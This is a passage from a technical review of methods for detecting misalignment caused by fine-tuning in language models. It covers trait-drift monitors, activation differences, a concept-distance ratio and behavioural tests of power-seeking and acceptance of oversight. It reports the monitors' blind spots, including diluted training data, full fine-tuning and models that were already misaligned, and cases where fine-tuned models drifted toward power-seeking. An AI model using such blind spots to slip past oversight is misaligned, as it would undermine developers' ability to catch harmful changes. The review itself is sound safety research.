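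The main experiments covered Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with a separate monitor for each. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated the monitors on 48 LoRA runs with four datasets: insecure code, harmful medical advice, a mixture containing some answers to harmful requests, and harmless mathematics. They tested the monitors on 36 runs with three other datasets: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation and number sequences with negative associations. The test runs contained 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous.

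The table compares the trait monitor with alternatives, using the version of each alternative that missed the fewest dangerous checkpoints.

| What the monitor measures | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift along seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Drift along one "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Seven main directions of drift, found without labels | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
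| Length of the mean shift | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Change in sparse-autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The choice of traits clearly helps. Seven directions for unrelated concepts such as humour and formality missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%. But the chosen traits' lead over the unsupervised measures is much smaller in AUROC than in missed checkpoints. Another version of the autoencoder monitor had an AUROC of 0.975 and still missed 41.9%, so a badly placed threshold caused some of its misses, as in Raju's comparison of drift measures.

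The length of the mean shift ranks checkpoints well partly because most of the safe ones had barely moved. Fine-tuning on number sequences was intended to make these models misaligned, but it did not, and it changed them little. Those runs supplied 156 of the 251 safe checkpoints. The other 95 came from runs that became dangerous at some point.

In a harder test, Nghiem and colleagues took a dataset of reckless advice about extreme sports and had GPT-4o write a safe answer to each prompt. They then trained copies on either the reckless answers or the safe ones. Training on safe answers still caused a lot of drift. In Llama, the harmless copies moved 72% as far as the dangerous ones, but the monitor's estimate of misalignment was only 21% as high. Across all four models, the monitors missed 6 of 96 dangerous checkpoints and raised two false alarms in 216 safe ones. Four of the six misses were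 in Qwen, which had only eight dangerous checkpoints. This experiment is the best evidence that the pattern across traits is more informative than the amount of drift.

### Where the trait monitor fails

The test datasets resembled the calibration data, although they were new to the monitors. Two of the three contained bad professional advice, and the misinformation set included medical topics. When Nghiem and colleagues left out each calibration dataset in turn and tested on it, the AUROC fell to 0.889. Without the medical advice in the calibration data, the monitors for Qwen and Gemma missed every dangerous checkpoint of the medical runs, and Llama's missed 85%.

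A lack of dangerous examples probably explains much of this. In another test, calibration included the reckless sports advice but no professional advice, and the monitors missed only 7.6% of the dangerous checkpoints in the advice runs. Removing the sports data as well raised the miss rate to 68% and left Qwen and Gemma with no dangerous calibration checkpoints. A developer who wants such a monitor must therefore first produce some misaligned copies of the model, though not necessarily with the same kind of data that causes the misalignment the monitor is meant to detect.

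The monitors also did worse under full fine-tuning. Without recalibration, their AUROC was 0.92 to 0.93, and the two nonlinear versions missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. Drift built up over about 60 steps with LoRA but levelled off by step 10 with full fine-tuning, so its size no longer indicated how far the misalignment had progressed. A lower threshold would have cut the random forest's miss rate to 8.9%, with 2.6% false alarms, but Nghiem and colleagues needed the test labels to find that threshold.

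The monitor also never raised an alarm for models that were already misaligned when training began, because it measures change from that starting point. It gives little advance warning. In 24 dangerous runs, the alarm came before the graded answers crossed the threshold four times, at the same checkpoint 16 times and afterwards four times. In practice, it is useful for deciding, with little computation, when to run a behavioural test.

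### Fifteen dimensions of behaviour

Most developers fine-tune on mathematics or code, not on bad advice. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (Elcock, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied this more common kind of fine-tuning in four chat models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. It measured 15 dimensions of safe behaviour, including refusal, truthfulness, sycophancy and acceptance of correction.

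Supervised fine-tuning of all weights changed the scores by an average of 4.96 percentage points. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct solutions instead of training the model to imitate examples, changed them by an average of 1.53 points. After supervised fine-tuning, 28 of the 60 combinations of model and dimension moved in the positive direction and 30 in the negative, so an internal measure of the amount of change could not have distinguished improvement from damage.

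For seven of the 15 dimensions, Elcock and colleagues also measured a concept inside the model. They collected pairs of contrasting examples, such as sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies, and calculated the distance between the two average representations. Their measure is the ratio

‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ after training / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ before training,

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages for the two kinds of example. A ratio below 1 means that the model separates them less than before. Across checkpoints, the ratio correlated with the change in behaviour as follows.

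| Concept | Correlation | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | −0.95 | 90% |
| Refusal | 0.81 | 66% |
| Self-awareness | 0.81 | 66% |
| Sycophancy | −0.78 | 61% |
| Stereotypes | 0.69 | 48% |
| Corrigibility | 0.65 | 42% |
| Coordination with other AI systems | 0.57 | 32% |

These relationships are close for such a simple measure. However, checkpoints from one run are not independent, and both quantities may change just because training continues. The sign of the relationship also differs between concepts, so a developer has to test the model's behaviour first to learn whether a falling ratio is good or bad.

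The ratio needs neither shared coordinates nor a fitted map, an advantage that the paper does not discuss. Rotation preserves distances, and a shift that moves both groups equally cancels out. The ratio could therefore in principle compare a model with a retrained version, but it cannot detect a concept whose direction has reversed, because the distance stays the same.

Total drift can be a misleading measure of behavioural change. In the same study, representations kept moving away from the original during supervised fine-tuning even while some behaviours, such as sycophancy, partly recovered. Elcock and colleagues conclude that stopping training early is unlikely to prevent all the damage, because much of it appears while the model is still learning the task. This differs from the finding in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, perhaps because gradual changes in ordinary behaviour start earlier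 than emergent misalignment.

### What the average difference reveals

Trait directions only show changes in traits that someone thought to include. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used a method that needs no such list. They ran an original model and its fine-tuned copy on 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. At a middle layer, they subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences separately for each of the first five token positions.

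They interpreted the average differences in two ways. First, they inserted one into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, and checked which words became likely. After training on risky financial advice, these included "stocks" and "investments". Second, they used the difference as a steering vector, which made the model write text like its fine-tuning data even when the user asked for something else.

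Minder and colleagues tested this on 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned on, for instance, false facts, harmful advice or a word-guessing game. They gave the results to a GPT-5 agent and asked it what each model had been trained for. With up to five further queries to the models, the agent identified the broad aim for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models was right for 39%, even with 50 queries. For three of the six models with emergent misalignment, the internal results alone revealed the bad training data or odd behaviour.

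Minder and colleagues caution that narrow fine-tuning may be unusually easy to detect. They suspect that the trace it leaves is a form of overfitting, since a model trained only on texts about one subject can lower its loss by always representing that subject. To test this, they computed the average difference between the two models' activity and, along that direction, replaced the fine-tuned model's activity with the original model's. Predictions of the fine-tuning data got worse, while predictions of ordinary text improved in two of the three models.

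Mixing ordinary texts into the fine-tuning data weakened the trace. One ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning texts reduced it substantially, and with equal amounts the agent no longer did well on any of the models tested. The mixing also made the models, especially Llama, learn the false facts less thoroughly. Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace, so a commercial update on varied data may well leave none either.

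### Why centring removes this signal

The average difference is the mean shift μ_Y − μ_X, which Procrustes alignment removes before it fits the rotation. After centring, the remaining difference for anchor i is

(yᵢ − μ_Y) − (xᵢ − μ_X)Q.

The alignment error averages to zero over the anchors for every rotation Q, because the centred vectors of each version sum to zero. It therefore contains none of the mean difference between versions that Minder and colleagues analyse. In the four-part split of a change, their whole signal is in the first part. If an engineer pools several token positions before centring, centring removes only the part of the difference that the positions share.

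The trait monitor's seven measurements are also projections of a mean shift, so they would all have been zero if the researchers had centred both versions on the same 115 prompts. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) takes the average shift from a base model to its chat version on insecure code, and finds that the activations of a misaligned copy drift back towards the base model in deeper layers. Centring the activations of each model on the same texts would have removed that movement too. Standard Procrustes alignment ignores mean shifts, so it misses some of the most successful internal signs of harmful fine-tuning.

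Centring removes less of the change when only some of the anchors move. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 anchors are harmful requests, and fine-tuning moves their representations by 1 unit in the same direction while the rest stay where they are. The average moves by 0.1, so after centring the harmful requests are still off by 0.9 and the others by 0.1. If all 10,000 anchors move by 1 unit in the same direction, centring removes the whole change. Weaker refusals could therefore still show up in the alignment error, but a general bias towards the subject of the training data would not.

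An engineer should save the mean shift before centring, because centring removes it. For a fine-tuned copy, computing the shift takes a single subtraction, and the result is already in the original model's coordinates.

### Known doses of harmful data

Behavioural tests need no access to a model's internals, but they are noisy, and their developers rarely state how small a change they can detect. Kaplan does so for a test with three sets of prompts. The first covers self-interest, meaning whether the model tries to gain resources or influence that its task does not require, and the second covers accepting human oversight. Each of these has 30 questions in six wordings. The third has 35 harmful requests. Every model version answers all the prompts twice, which shows how much two samples differ when the model is the same.

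Kaplan then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 medical questions, varying only the share of harmful answers. The reference was a copy trained only on correct answers, to isolate the effect of the harmful content. Kaplan also measured the traits inside the same models using Nghiem and colleagues' code. The table gives the results for Qwen. The middle columns show the percentage-point change in the share of acceptable answers about self-interest. The last column shows the internal shift towards power-seeking, relative to the shift at 100% harmful data.

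| Harmful share of the data | Answers, reasoning on | Answers, reasoning off | Internal power-seeking reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% |

When Qwen could reason before answering, its behaviour seemed unaffected until 90% of the training answers were harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose, in step with the internal measurement. This strongly supports using internal measurements, since a model that had changed a great deal would have passed a behavioural test with reasoning on, the default setting. It also supports better behavioural tests, because switching off reasoning revealed the same change without access to the model's internals.

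The internal readings were less good at identifying harm. By this measure, the copy trained only on correct advice shifted towards power-seeking, and replacing all the correct answers with harmful ones made the shift only about one and a half times as large. Yet the copy trained on correct advice gave slightly better answers about self-interest than the original model. With reasoning off, however, its refusal rate for harmful requests was 31 percentage points lower than the original's, so some of the internal change may have reflected real damage of another kind.

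Two training runs with different seeds also differed by up to about 20% of the full shift on some traits. For power-seeking, the difference was 16%, almost as large as the reading at a 25% dose. The behavioural test did not detect a clear change at that dose either, so neither method was obviously more sensitive.

These results are consistent with the trait monitor's low false-alarm rate, because Kaplan read each trait by itself, whereas the monitor was calibrated on the drift seen in harmless training runs. Both studies suggest that a raw trait reading, like a raw alignment error, means little unless it is compared with readings from matched harmless copies.

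The behavioural test could detect changes of about 3 percentage points when nearly all of the reference model's answers were acceptable, and of 6.5 to 11 points otherwise. Most of the noise came from the models' randomness and little from the grader, so adding questions improves precision more than improving the grader does. Rare misbehaviour is much harder to measure. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each version.

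### What each method needs

The methods differ most in what a developer must know or have before using them.

| Method | Shared coordinates | Concepts chosen in advance | Labelled data | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes alignment error | not needed, since the rotation supplies them | none | none for the error itself, but tested harmless copies for a threshold | activations |
| Trait monitor | needed | seven traits | contrasting prompts and graded training runs, some of them dangerous | activations |
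| Distance between concept averages | not needed | one per measurement | contrasting examples | activations |
| Average activation difference | needed | none | none | activations |
| Behavioural test | not needed | behaviours to test | questions and a grader | answers only |

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proposes a measure that, unlike those above, requires the developer to analyse the weights. It calculates how much the change in the weights overlaps with the weight directions on which safe behaviour most depends. The paper finds that greater overlap predicts greater harm. Developers can use the measure before anyone has observed a failure, but it needs matching weights in both versions, so it is unsuitable for a model retrained from scratch.

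The alignment error and the average difference are the only two measurements in the table that don't require a list of concerns to check for. They complement each other because the alignment error excludes the mean shift, which is what the average difference measures. For a narrowly fine-tuned copy, the average difference is the better first check because it takes less compute and suggests what the training was about. The alignment error gives only an amount and the anchors on which it is largest.

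### When a rotation helps

A fine-tuned copy usually needs no rotation to be compared with the original, and fitting one can remove part of the change. Checkpoints may even share coordinates through much of pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took character-trait directions from early checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and used them to steer the finished chat model, apparently without any fitted map. The directions worked, though they became stable only gradually. McCann did have to rotate between early and late checkpoints of a Pythia network, which is a much smaller model.

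The old trait directions are useless on a retrained model without conversion. A developer can convert them with a rotation or extract new ones. Extracting new ones is often easier, because the procedure of Nghiem and colleagues needs 2,100 prompts for all seven traits and no graded behaviour. As with probes, a rotation makes sense mainly when the developer can't use the original data again. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) gives an example from image generation, in which it derives a safety direction from unsafe examples in one model and transfers it to another with a map fitted only on harmless prompts. A rigid map is one of the types it tries.

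Converted directions are better suited to ranking prompts than to measuring a mean shift. Even with 20,000 anchors, the rotated probes of Alpman and Altun had an average cosine of only 0.43 with the new model's own probes. A direction with that cosine has a component at right angles to the intended direction that is 90% of its length. If the average representation moves by 1 unit along the true trait direction and by 5 units in an unrelated direction, the trait contributes 0.43 to the shift measured along the converted direction, but the unrelated movement can add or subtract up to 4.5. This example may be too pessimistic, because the new model's own probes are also imprecise. But large unrelated shifts are likely between retrained models, so the measured shift would need to be compared with a baseline from other retrained versions.

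Even a perfect conversion would not guarantee detecting harmful changes, since the rotated sycophancy probes described earlier failed to predict how the new model's behaviour differed from the old one's.

No study found so far tests the Procrustes alignment error directly against misaligned behaviour. The nearest evidence comes from CKA, which also ignores rotations and mean shifts. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) divides the CKA distance between a model and its fine-tuned version on 300 harmful prompts by the distance on 300 harmless ones. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the ratio was 1.45 to 2.27 in layers 20 to 26 and slightly below 1 in layers 12 to 16. Representations of harmful prompts had therefore changed more than those of harmless ones, but only in some layers. The paper uses the ratio to locate the relevant layers, not to warn of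 harmful changes.

*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) compares CKA with behaviour more directly, but across different system prompts for the same model. Among the 17 models tested, those whose representations changed through more of their depth tended to produce more varied text (a rank correlation of 0.76). CKA and Procrustes scores correlated at 0.99, so Procrustes would probably have given a similar result. However, more varied text is not necessarily harmful.

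A direct test could use existing models. Nghiem and colleagues graded the behaviour of more than a thousand checkpoints, and the amount of harmful data is known for each copy in Kaplan's series. One could calculate the mean shift, rotation, scale and shape parts for each version and check which of them predicts the grades when the number of training steps is held constant. The 115 neutral prompts would be too few to fit the rotation, so the test would need several thousand more anchors, including some harmful requests.
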